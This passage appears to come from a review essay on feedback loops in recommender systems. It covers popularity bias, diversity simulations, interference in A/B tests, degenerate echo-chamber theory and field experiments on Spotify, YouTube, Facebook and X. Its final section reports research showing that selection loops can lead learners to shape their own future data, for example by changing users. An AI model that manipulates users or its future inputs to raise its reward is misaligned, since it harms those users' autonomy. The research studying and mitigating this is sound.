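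*Evolution of Popularity Bias (2022)* gives the feedback loop a smaller role. It compares recommendations with and without a closed loop and finds that the loop worsens the bias towards popular items, but that the bias comes mainly from some items naturally having larger audiences and from the model favouring them from the start. This is compatible with the restaurant results, because a loop could add only moderately to the attention that popular items receive and still be the main reason that the least popular ones disappear.

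### Diversity across users and over time

Two simulations from the same research group seem to give conflicting results on whether feedback loops make individual consumption more diverse. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people to simulate two years of shopping with monthly retraining. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a person chooses from the recommendations instead of independently.

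As adoption rose from 0 to 100 percent, each person's purchases became more evenly spread. By the end of the run, the average individual Gini coefficient was 11 to 35 percent lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the algorithm. Most algorithms also concentrated total sales on fewer products. The average overlap between shoppers more than doubled with the LightGCN algorithm but fell by a third with NeuMF. Barlacchi and colleagues concluded that the loop makes individuals' purchases more diverse but collective demand less diverse.

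Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (February 2026). They simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, again with monthly retraining for two years. At the end of the run, individuals' consumption was still more even at higher adoption rates, strongly so for music but only slightly for shopping. But when they held the adoption rate fixed, individual diversity fell from month to month under every algorithm.

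These results are compatible because the 2025 conclusion comes from comparing groups at the end, and the 2026 one from comparing each group with its own past. As an invented example, suppose everyone starts with a diversity score of 60. After two years, people who ignore the recommendations score 40 and people who follow them score 50. The followers are then more diverse than the others, but less diverse than they were at the start.

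Neither study shows that retraining caused the decline, because neither compares the retrained model with a frozen one. In the 2026 study, Barlacchi and colleagues report that diversity fell at every adoption rate they simulated, including zero. At that rate nobody follows the recommendations, so the recommender cannot be narrowing people's choices.

One possible cause is how the simulation models independent choices. It draws 40 percent of the options from things the person has bought before, 40 percent from popular items and 20 percent from items new to them, and it updates these lists every month. A person's past choices therefore shape their later ones even without the recommender.

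The measure may also create some of the decline. It calculates the Gini coefficient over the items in a person's history, so it reflects how evenly they use those items rather than how many different items they try. Suppose someone buys coffee and one new product every month. After a month, they have bought each item once, and their Gini coefficient is 0. After a year, they have bought coffee 12 times and 12 other products once each, and the coefficient is 0.42. The measure shows a large loss of diversity even though their habits haven't changed. If the monthly figures cover each person's whole history, as the definition suggests, this effect probably accounts for some of the reported decline.

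A frozen control would help with both problems, because people's independent habits and the growing history would affect both the frozen and retrained models. The difference between the two models would therefore be a much better guide to the effect of retraining.

### The missing comparison of retraining speeds

Chaney and colleagues retrained every round, while the restaurant study used weekly retraining and the shopping and music simulations used monthly retraining. Comparing their results can't isolate the effect of retraining speed, because the studies differ in almost everything else. In the 2018 simulation, overlap grew with the number of retraining rounds, but every extra round also gave users more time with the recommender, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of speed either.

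No published study appears to have varied only a recommender's retraining interval and measured the effect on the feedback loop. Monolith's test varied the interval but used stored logs, which the model couldn't influence. The simulations in this section let the model influence the data but kept the interval fixed. In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues wrote that the frequency of retraining probably affects the outcome, and left the question to future work. Existing tools could support such a study. For example, *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect (2024)* describes a simulation that retrains its model every T steps, so researchers could vary T.

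Suppose a restaurant gets one visit every four weeks on average, at random times, and a recommender is trained only on the last 16 weeks of visits. If it retrains when those 16 weeks contain no visits to the restaurant, it drops the restaurant permanently. Any particular 16-week period has a 1.8 percent chance of containing no visits.

- A model that retrains every 16 weeks makes nine such checks in three years. It has about a 15 percent chance of dropping the restaurant.
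- A model that retrains every week will notice almost any 16-week gap, whenever it begins. Its chance of dropping the restaurant is about 47 percent.

The two models have the same memory, and the restaurant is equally popular in both cases. Faster retraining does more damage here because each retraining is another chance for bad luck to have a permanent effect. The result would be different if people sometimes found the restaurant on their own. A single visit would then bring it back into the data, and the weekly model would start recommending it again within a week, while the slower one could take up to 16 weeks. So the effect of retraining speed may depend on whether items can get back into the data without being recommended.

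A proper test would run the same simulation with hourly, daily and weekly retraining, and with a frozen model as a control. The retrained versions would need the same length of memory and total amount of training. Otherwise, the results could mix the effect of delivering updates more often with the effect of learning more from each day's data.

### Why an ordinary live test can miss the loop

Companies usually evaluate a new recommender with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare the results. It is difficult to compare a retrained model with a frozen one this way because both groups' behaviour often goes into the same training log.

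*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models (2023)* explains that an A/B test assumes one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. Models that share training data break this assumption because each learns from behaviour that the other caused. One group can also affect the other through shared inputs, such as item embeddings that update during the test, even if the recommendation models themselves don't change.

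*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing (2025)* gives an example of a test in which a new algorithm shows more recently published content. Its users engage with that content, and their responses enter the shared log. The old algorithm trains on the log and learns to recommend the same content, so the two algorithms become more alike and the test no longer measures the full effect of the change.

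Suppose a company runs an A/B test in which one group gets the frozen model and the other gets the retrained model, and the retrained model learns from both groups' data. The theoretical example of items A and B, in which repeated retraining put the weaker item first, shows how much of retraining's effect this shared log could hide.

With equal groups, half of its training data reflect the frozen model's predictions. Its prediction f for item A then settles where:

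f = 1 + 0.5 × (0.5f + 0.5 × 1.0)

This gives 1.67. The table shows the same calculation for both items.

| Model | Training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Collected before the test | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Retrained | Only its own users | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Retrained, with 50% of users | Everyone | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| Retrained, with 10% of users | Everyone | 1.53 | 1.40 |

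With a shared log, the retrained model keeps A ahead of B during the test. B takes the lead only after the company gives the retrained model to everyone and the frozen model stops influencing the data. Smaller tests hide more of this effect because a smaller share of the retrained model's data comes from its own users. The Twitter test of delayed clicks had this weakness.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the same problem from their work at the games platform Roblox. They argue that a model's results in a small test can differ substantially from its effect after full deployment, because the existing system shaped the data the new model learns from.

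The most direct solution is to separate the logs, so that each model learns only from the users it serves. Yandex Music's filter does part of this by keeping experimental data out of the main model. To measure the loop in the experimental model, the company would also have to keep the main model's data out of the experimental one.

Separating the data gives each model less to learn from. In a test on 1 percent of users, the new model would lose 99 percent of the available data and might perform badly for that reason alone. Groups of different sizes also make the comparison unfair. One solution is to use groups of equal size and train each model only on its own group's data. Both models are then weaker than in full deployment, but to the same degree.

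*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms (2023)* compares separate logs with two other designs. One divides the items as well as the users, so that a video's success in one group can't affect its place in the other. The other assigns each cluster of users to a single version, which helps if people in different clusters have little influence on each other's recommendations. All three designs had advantages and drawbacks in theory and simulation. The paper also analyses a real test that assigned whole countries to different versions, but its comparison of results before and after the change can't rule out other causes.

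Some of the data may also be safe to share. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests (2023)* trains an additional model to estimate how likely each example was to come from each group, and uses these estimates to weight the examples. An example that could easily have come from the new model's own users then counts for more in that model's training.

Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, use a simpler filter for advertising auctions. A model borrows a record from the other group only if the two models would have made similar decisions about which advertisement to show and how much to bid. They tested this in a simulation against a reference model that had served all the traffic and learned only from its own results. They measured how far each model's choices departed from the reference, on a scale where lower is better:

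| Training data | Departure from the reference |
|---|---|
| Shared log | 6.61 |
| Separate logs | 0.80 |
| Separate logs plus records where both models chose the same advertisement | 0.51 |

Keeping separate logs for each group removed most of the distortion. Adding back the 22 percent of the other group's records that passed the filter reduced it a little further, probably because the model had more training data.

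The live results are much less certain. Oh and colleagues ran a three-day test with one advertiser. The average cost per click, in local currency, was 19.6 for the reference model, 9.7 for the model trained on the shared log and 10.7 for the one trained on separate logs. Two filtered versions came closer to the reference, at 20.0 and 24.9. But the 95 percent ranges for the reference model (13 to 32) and the shared-log model (6 to 20) overlap, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

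The team also froze all five models during the comparison, which kept them from learning from one another but also stopped the feedback loop. To measure what retraining adds on a live service, a company would have to let one model keep learning from its own users while keeping its data separate from the frozen model's.

The comparison would also need to control for the frozen model's age, since that model would have no data on new videos. A third group could help if its model were retrained on the same schedule but with data from randomly chosen recommendations. The difference between the two retrained models would then reflect the feedback loop more than freshness, if both had similar amounts of data.

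Such a test would have to run much longer than usual. In the restaurant study, no venue could count as lost until three months had passed, and in Boston the gap between the retrained and frozen models was still widening in the third year.

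## Checking whether users' interests change

Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users fixed tastes. If a feed can change what people want, it can also change what they click on, which gives the feedback loop a second route that works even if the company never retrains its model.

Theory can work out what would follow if recommendations changed people's interests. Whether they do is a question for experiments on real people.

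### Separating the user from the recommender

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical study from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. An echo chamber occurs when a user's interest in an item or category grows or shrinks with repeated exposure. A filter bubble occurs when the system selects only limited content to show. A feed that shows only football to someone whose interest in football never changes is a filter bubble without an echo chamber.

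To study the echo chamber alone, Jiang and colleagues imagine a recommender that has only one item and shows it forever. It has no choices to make, so any change in the user's interest comes from how the user reacts. They write that interest as a number, μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. Each showing changes μ by an amount that can depend on μ's current value and on chance.

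They call the process degenerate if the user's interest moves without bound away from where it began. With several items, they measure the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If interest in one topic rises by 3 and interest in another falls by 4, the distance is 5. Degeneracy comes in two strengths:

- Under weak degeneracy, the distance passes every limit sooner or later, but the user's interest may return to normal in between.
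- Under strong degeneracy, the distance passes every limit and eventually stays beyond it.

Their first theorem gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be a threshold such that showing an item always has a chance of raising a user's interest when that interest is at or above the threshold, and always has a chance of lowering it when it is at or below the threshold. The only other condition is a technical one, that these chances vary smoothly.

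Those conditions are so easy to meet that weak degeneracy can be harmless. Suppose each showing moves a user's interest by one unit and, whenever the interest is away from its starting point, the move has a 90 percent chance of going back towards it. The theorem applies, because there is always some chance of moving further away. But the interest would take about 980 million showings, on average, to get ten units from its starting point.

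The second theorem gives stricter conditions, under which strong degeneracy occurs. A single showing must not change interest by more than a fixed amount. Once interest is high enough, it must rise on average by at least some fixed amount with each showing, and once it is low enough, it must fall on average by at least that amount. Interest then diverges permanently to plus or minus infinity. This is closer to what people usually mean by an echo chamber, since liking something leads to liking it more.

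### A simulated user who clicks

For their simulation, Jiang and colleagues use a simple rule. The probability that the user clicks on an item is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

A click raises the user's interest in the item by δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. The average change per showing is therefore:

δ × (2p − 1)

For an item with a δ of 0.01, a user whose interest is 0 is equally likely to click or not, so the average change in interest is zero. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73 percent of the time, and interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At 3, the user clicks 95 percent of the time, and the average rise is 0.009. At −1, interest falls by an average of 0.0046 per showing.

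The researchers drew each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest and a non-click raises it. Clicking on a kettle might lower someone's interest in kettles if they have just bought one, for example. Jiang and colleagues' second theorem applies only when δ is positive, although they write that it shows interest in every item going to infinity. When δ is negative, the average change pulls interest back towards zero, and only the weaker theorem applies.

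In the main simulation, a system showed one user 5 of 100 items at each step for 5,000 steps. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times with each of five systems and divided the distance the user's interests had moved by the number of steps. The table lists the systems by this rate, from fastest to slowest.

| System | How it chooses the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | It knows every δ and shows the items with the five largest |
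| Oracle | It knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest |
| Thompson sampling | It draws a plausible click rate for each item from that item's record and shows the five highest draws |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | It adds a bonus to each item's click rate, larger for items it has shown less, and shows the five highest totals |
| Random | It picks five items at random |

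Thompson sampling and UCB both explore, meaning they show some items to learn about them even though the model doesn't rank them highest. Thompson sampling draws a possible click rate for each item. For an item with one click from two showings, the draws typically differ from 50 percent by about 22 points. After 500 clicks from 1,000 showings, they typically differ by under 2 points, so a little-known item gets high draws more often than a well-known one with the same click rate. UCB adds a bonus to each item's click rate, and the bonus is larger for items with fewer showings. After 1,000 steps, it is about 1.5 for an item with 10 showings and 0.2 for one with 500. Since a click rate can't exceed 1, UCB ranks the item with 10 showings above the other. UCB also shows every new item once before it repeats any.

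Under every system except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The random system showed each item about 250 times on average, while an item shown at every step would appear 5,000 times. The user's interests still drifted under the random system, but much more slowly. So in this model, a filter bubble speeds up the echo chamber, but removing the bubble doesn't prevent it.

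### Why a little noise speeds it up

Jiang and colleagues tested how random errors in the ranking affect this process by adding noise to the oracle's knowledge of the user's interests. Large amounts of noise slowed degeneracy, as one would expect, since errors spread the showings over more items. But a small amount made degeneracy faster than it was with no noise.

This happens because the oracle ranks items by how much the user likes them now, not by how fast that liking can grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one slot and two items. Interest in item P starts at 0.9 with a δ of 0.001, and interest in item Q starts at 0.5 with a δ of 0.009. The exact oracle always shows P and never shows Q, so interest in P rises slowly. After 1,000 showings, it can have risen by at most 1.

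If each score has a random error of up to 1 in either direction, Q wins about a third of the early rounds. The user's interest in Q grows several times as fast per showing as their interest in P, so Q usually overtakes P. From then on the system mostly shows Q, and interest in it can rise by up to 9 in 1,000 showings. The noise therefore helps the system find the item that changes the user most. With much more noise, the system chooses almost at random for a long time, and the showings remain spread out.

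This is a reason for caution about using exploration as a safeguard. Exploration can rescue an unlucky item, like video B in the earlier example, but it can also find the items that the user is most prone to become absorbed in. The outcome then depends on whether the system keeps exploring after it finds them.

### How a growing pool can stop it

Under the click rule, an item that appears only a few times can't change the user's interests much. With 100 items and 5 showings per step, some items must appear repeatedly. A larger pool slowed the change in interests under Thompson sampling, UCB and the random system, because they spread their showings over more items. It sped up the change under both oracles, because a larger pool contains more extreme items and the oracles don't have to search for them. Jiang and colleagues regard a large fixed pool as a temporary remedy, because exploration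 eventually ends.

A pool that keeps growing can do better. The researchers started with 100 items and tested three growth rates for 10,000 steps, with ten runs of each:

| Growth of the pool | Items at the end | Average showings per item | Systems whose degeneracy stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | None |
| Five times the square root of the number of steps | 600 | 83 | Random and, nearly, UCB |
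| Five new items per step | 50,100 | 1 | Random, UCB and Thompson sampling |

At the fastest rate, new items arrive as quickly as the system can show them, so it could in principle show each item once and never repeat it. At the middle rate, the average number of showings per item keeps rising, but slowly. The random system's apparent success at that rate may therefore be partly due to the length of the run, since 83 showings can't shift interest in any item by more than 0.83.

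Neither oracle stopped degenerating at any rate of adding new items. The ordinary oracle finds five items that the user likes more and more, and doesn't recommend items added later. No real system has an oracle's knowledge, but better prediction brings a system closer to it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an accurate model often leads to fast degeneracy.

The remedy also depends on what counts as an item. For Jiang and colleagues, an item can be a whole category, such as a type of news. A video service might receive a million new football videos that all belong to one category. If the reinforcement acts on a person's interest in football as a whole, those uploads add no new items to the pool.

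### Speed in clicks and speed in hours

This study measures speed as change per interaction. The 5,000 steps contain 25,000 showings, which would take 250 days for someone who sees 100 items a day and 50 days for someone who sees 500. The second person's interests would change five times as fast per day, even though the company trains its model the same way.

Jiang and colleagues also don't compare update intervals. Thompson sampling and UCB update after every step, never at longer intervals such as an hour or a day. The fastest and slowest systems in their ranking both ignore the user's clicks. With a fixed pool, the optimal oracle shows the same five items at every step, as a frozen model might. The ranking therefore reflects which items the systems show and how often they repeat them. Faster training could matter if it led a system to the most reinforcing items sooner, but it could also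 help the system drop an item sooner when clicks decline.

The simulation assumes the reinforcement, too. In a simpler version of their model, without chance, Jiang and colleagues let each showing change interest as follows:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is 0.1, b is 0 and interest starts at 1, it reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.2, interest levels off at 2, however often the system shows the item. People could react to a video in either way, and we need data from them to find out which is more common. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) makes even stronger assumptions, since its simulated film viewers accept every recommendation and give exactly the rating the model predicted.

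Interest is also hard to measure because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe it directly. In their model, a rise in μ from 5 to 50 would be an enormous change in interest, but it would raise the click rate only from 99.3 percent to almost exactly 100, a difference that would barely show in a platform's logs.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Experiments avoid assumptions about how people react, though they measure behaviour and stated opinions instead of μ. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment in 2019 with 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with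 people of the same gender, age group and country.

Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 29 percent. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have started listening. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues used the entropy of each listener's podcast categories:

entropy = −(the sum, over categories, of share × ln(share))

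Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0. Someone who splits their listening evenly between comedy and news scores 0.69, and a 90–10 split scores 0.33. Among people who streamed anything, the average score was 11.5 percent lower in the personalised group. This comparison could mislead, because personalisation drew in new listeners who may have tried only one podcast. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened anyway, whose average score fell by 0.07.

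Each person's listening became narrower, but listeners became about 6 percent more different from one another on the study's measure. An earlier field experiment on sales found that individual variety stayed the same or rose, while sales as a whole became less diverse. Holtz and colleagues think the results conflict because the studies used different algorithms, settings and measures. The earlier study counted products, while theirs counted categories, and a person can buy more products from fewer categories.

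Spotify chose all the recommendations from data collected before the experiment and never updated them. It also removed the row once a person had streamed or followed any podcast. So neither retraining nor a long series of recommendations can have caused the narrowing.

It is less clear whether anyone's tastes changed. Streams from other parts of the app, such as search and the user's library, also rose by 10 percent in the personalised group, and their variety fell by 3 percent. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people seek out for themselves. But the same pattern could appear without any change in taste if people discovered podcasts on the home page and returned to them through the library.

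### Partisan videos on a copy of YouTube

Surveys can come closer to measuring a change in the person. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change political opinions. They built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people in the United States for four experiments.

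In three of the experiments, participants saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next, up to a total of five videos. After each video, the site offered four more from YouTube's real recommendations. The balanced version offered two from each side of the debate. The slanted version offered three on the same side as the video the person had just watched and one from the other side. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

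The slant raised the share of videos people watched that came from their own side by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. If people had chosen at random, the share would have risen by about 12 points, simply because the site offered them more such videos.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. The researchers scored opinions from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. Two of the three experiments found no significant effect of the slant. The third found shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16 percent of people moving one step on every five-point question. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. They also found that the first video itself affected some moderates, so the survey could detect persuasion.

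In a comparison that bears directly on the click rule, Liu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned moderates to a liberal or conservative first video. With balanced recommendations, both groups then chose from the same mix, so a difference in their choices would suggest that the first video had changed their interest. The researchers found no such difference.

But this is weak evidence against reinforcement. In the simulation, one click moves interest by at most 0.01, which changes the probability of another click by at most a quarter of a percentage point. An experiment of this size would miss an effect that small, though the effect could still add up over thousands of videos. Jiang and colleagues chose the size of this change without fitting it to human behaviour, so a real click could move interest much more, much less or not at all.

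In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. The team also found that YouTube's recommendations after an extreme video were slightly more moderate. However, the data excluded personalisation based on viewing history, so they don't show how a feed changes as a user's history builds up over months.

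### Switching an algorithm off and on

Larger experiments have changed people's real feeds for weeks or months. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics summarises the results in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platforms than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Switching the ranking off therefore cut participants' time by about a fifth.

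It also changed what they saw. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources increased by 69 percent, while uncivil posts fell by 43 percent. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party.

Two related experiments gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of them. Eight measures of attitudes didn't detectably change. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes an experiment with about 23,000 users that removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. Those people saw much less political news and knew less about current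 events, but their political attitudes stayed the same.

These results could mean that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes, or that the algorithm had already had its effect and switching it off doesn't undo it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment that tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, with 4,965 US users in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other, regardless of which they had used before.

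Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their overall views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, a small but statistically clear shift. Their party loyalties and affective polarisation didn't change.

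Among the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these views. This agrees with the Meta result. Because this group was larger, the researchers are unlikely to have missed an effect of the same size by chance.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0 percent followed at least one conservative account from the researchers' list, compared with 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. People keep following such accounts after they leave the algorithmic feed. The researchers found that, in a chronological feed, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those who hadn't.

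Following accounts can create a feedback loop without any retraining. When a person follows an account they found through the ranking, the follow changes every later feed. Freezing the model's weights wouldn't reverse this, because the list of followed accounts is an input to the model. Removing the model wouldn't reverse it either, because the chronological feed uses the same list.

The explanation isn't certain. About a quarter of participants had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and on average they were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react to it differently in ways a survey doesn't measure.

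### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Length | What people did | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, Holtz and colleagues | Personalised podcasts instead of popular ones | 2 weeks | More streams, less variety per person | Not measured |
| Copy of YouTube, Liu, Hu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations instead of balanced ones | 23 minutes on average | Watched more videos from one side | Almost no change |
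| Facebook and Instagram, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics | Ranking switched off | 3 months | Spent less time on the platforms | No significant change |
| X, Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | 7 weeks | Engaged more and followed more conservative accounts | More conservative on policy and current events |
| X, Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 7 weeks | No significant change in accounts followed | No significant change |

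Feeds clearly change what people do, but they change attitudes less often. The length of exposure can't be the whole reason, because seven weeks on X changed some views while three months on Facebook and Instagram changed none. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). This changed affective polarisation, which seven weeks of X's own algorithm had not.

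The results probably differ because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues selected the posts most likely to affect feelings about the other party. Turning a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. For example, Facebook's chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events, where people may still be making up their minds, but none in party loyalty, which is usually much more settled.

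The timing of the Meta experiments may also have hidden an effect. In an interview published in Stars and Stripes (2023), former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen argued that by the autumn of 2020, many users had already joined very large groups and Meta had introduced some of its most aggressive election safeguards. If so, years of algorithmic influence had already shaped the chronological feed, and the ranked feed was milder than usual.

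The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the possibility that ranking also changes what people write. If hostile posts attract more responses under a ranked feed, people may write more of them, and everyone sees the result whichever feed they use. Comparing two groups of readers on the same platform doesn't measure effects that both groups share.

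### What a test of training speed would have to measure

None of these experiments controlled how fast a model learned. The Spotify recommendations never changed, and the copy of YouTube followed a fixed rule. Facebook, Instagram and X ran their ranking models on schedules that the researchers didn't set. People who switched to X's algorithm got posts from unfamiliar accounts, posts in a different order and the results of any retraining at the same time. A model that had stopped learning might have changed their views in the same way if it had promoted the same posts.

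ByteDance's live comparison of online and batch training did vary how the model learned, but its engineers reported only AUC.

A test that combined the two would give one group a model with hourly updates and another group the same model with daily updates, and would keep their training logs separate. At the end, both groups would use the same feed for a while, preferably one that neither model had chosen. Any remaining difference in their choices would have to come from the users, since the feed would be the same. The X results suggest that the researchers should also record which accounts each group follows and include new users, since earlier algorithms may still affect the choices of long-standing users.

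Researchers would also need to count impressions. If hourly updates make a feed more engaging, the people who get them will see more items per day. Their interests might then change more each day even if each item affected them no more than before. A company could get the same result by persuading people to scroll for longer.

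## Telling accidental drift from a reward for changing users

If such a test found that people's interests had moved, it would not show why. A recommender can change its users by accident, because people react to what they see. Its training can also reward a model for changing them, for instance by making them more predictable or easier to keep in the app. If training rewards the change, a more capable model will tend to produce more of it, so engineers who improve the model may make the problem worse. An accidental change can be just as large, but training doesn't push the model to increase it.

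### When later clicks count

An ordinary click predictor learns from one impression at a time. Suppose a service will show someone two videos in a row, and the first can be either a cookery video or a celebrity rumour. The rumour gets fewer clicks, but it makes people more likely to click on whatever comes next.

| First video | Chance of a click on it | Chance of a click on the next video | Expected clicks |
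|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Rumour | 8% | 14% | 0.22 |

A model fitted to each impression separately learns click rates of 10% and 8% and puts the cookery video first. The extra clicks that follow a rumour are logged as successes for the second video. If the objective adds up the clicks on both videos, the rumour ranks first, entirely because of its effect on the viewer. The ranking also depends on how much the later click counts. If it counts half as much as an immediate click, both choices score 0.15.

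An objective that counts later clicks rewards any change in the user that produces them, whether or not the user would welcome it. The sums would be the same if the second row described the first lesson of a guitar course.

A company can create a reward for changing users without altering the model's objective. Suppose it has two click predictors, both trained one impression at a time, and a quirk of their settings leads one to start people on cookery and the other on rumours. If starting on rumours makes people click more later, and the company tests both models on live users and keeps the one with more clicks per person, it will keep the second. This selection rewards changing users, even though neither model was trained to do so.

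### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. The term is neutral, and it also covers a working collision alarm, which changes its own data because drivers brake. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023), for example, describes it as a system altering the data in pursuit of reward.

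Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited training. A change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the scoring method stays the same.

Two small tests check whether a model learns to influence what it will have to predict later. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that are both centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round and makes the next round easier. A model fails the test if it learns to make the next round easier in this way.

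The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, while cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. The researchers trained the learner on the current round's reward alone, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

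Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. They often failed when the researchers added an outer loop, a second process that compares whole learners and keeps the better ones. The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Failures were especially common when populations were large and selection was frequent.

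There seem to be two reasons. One is that an outer loop can optimise over a longer period than the learners inside it. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round.

The other reason is that a learner's reward in any one round already reflects how it behaved before. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so comparing them on a single round favours the cooperator. This explains why population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every round.

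This second effect doesn't need an outer loop. The researchers trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time. Whenever it defected repeatedly, its earlier defections lowered the reward, and its estimates began to favor cooperating. These failures required a contrived start, with one invented memory of a bad defection; otherwise the algorithm always learned to defect. Still, when a recommender learns from its own logs, its data also mix the effects of present and past choices, so scoring one impression at a time isn't a complete guarantee.

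The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner improves its future situation, another gets the benefit. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs showed mostly cooperative behaviour.

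### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top, and the user clicks on something. That type of user then becomes more or less likely to return, by 0.03 times their interest in the top article. Their interest in that type of article also rises by 0.003, and then all their interests are rescaled.

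The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict the next click. In each of 20 trials, the researchers ran 20 copies of it, each with its own users. They compared ordinary training to training with an outer loop, which replaced the four least accurate copies with duplicates of the four most accurate every 10 steps.

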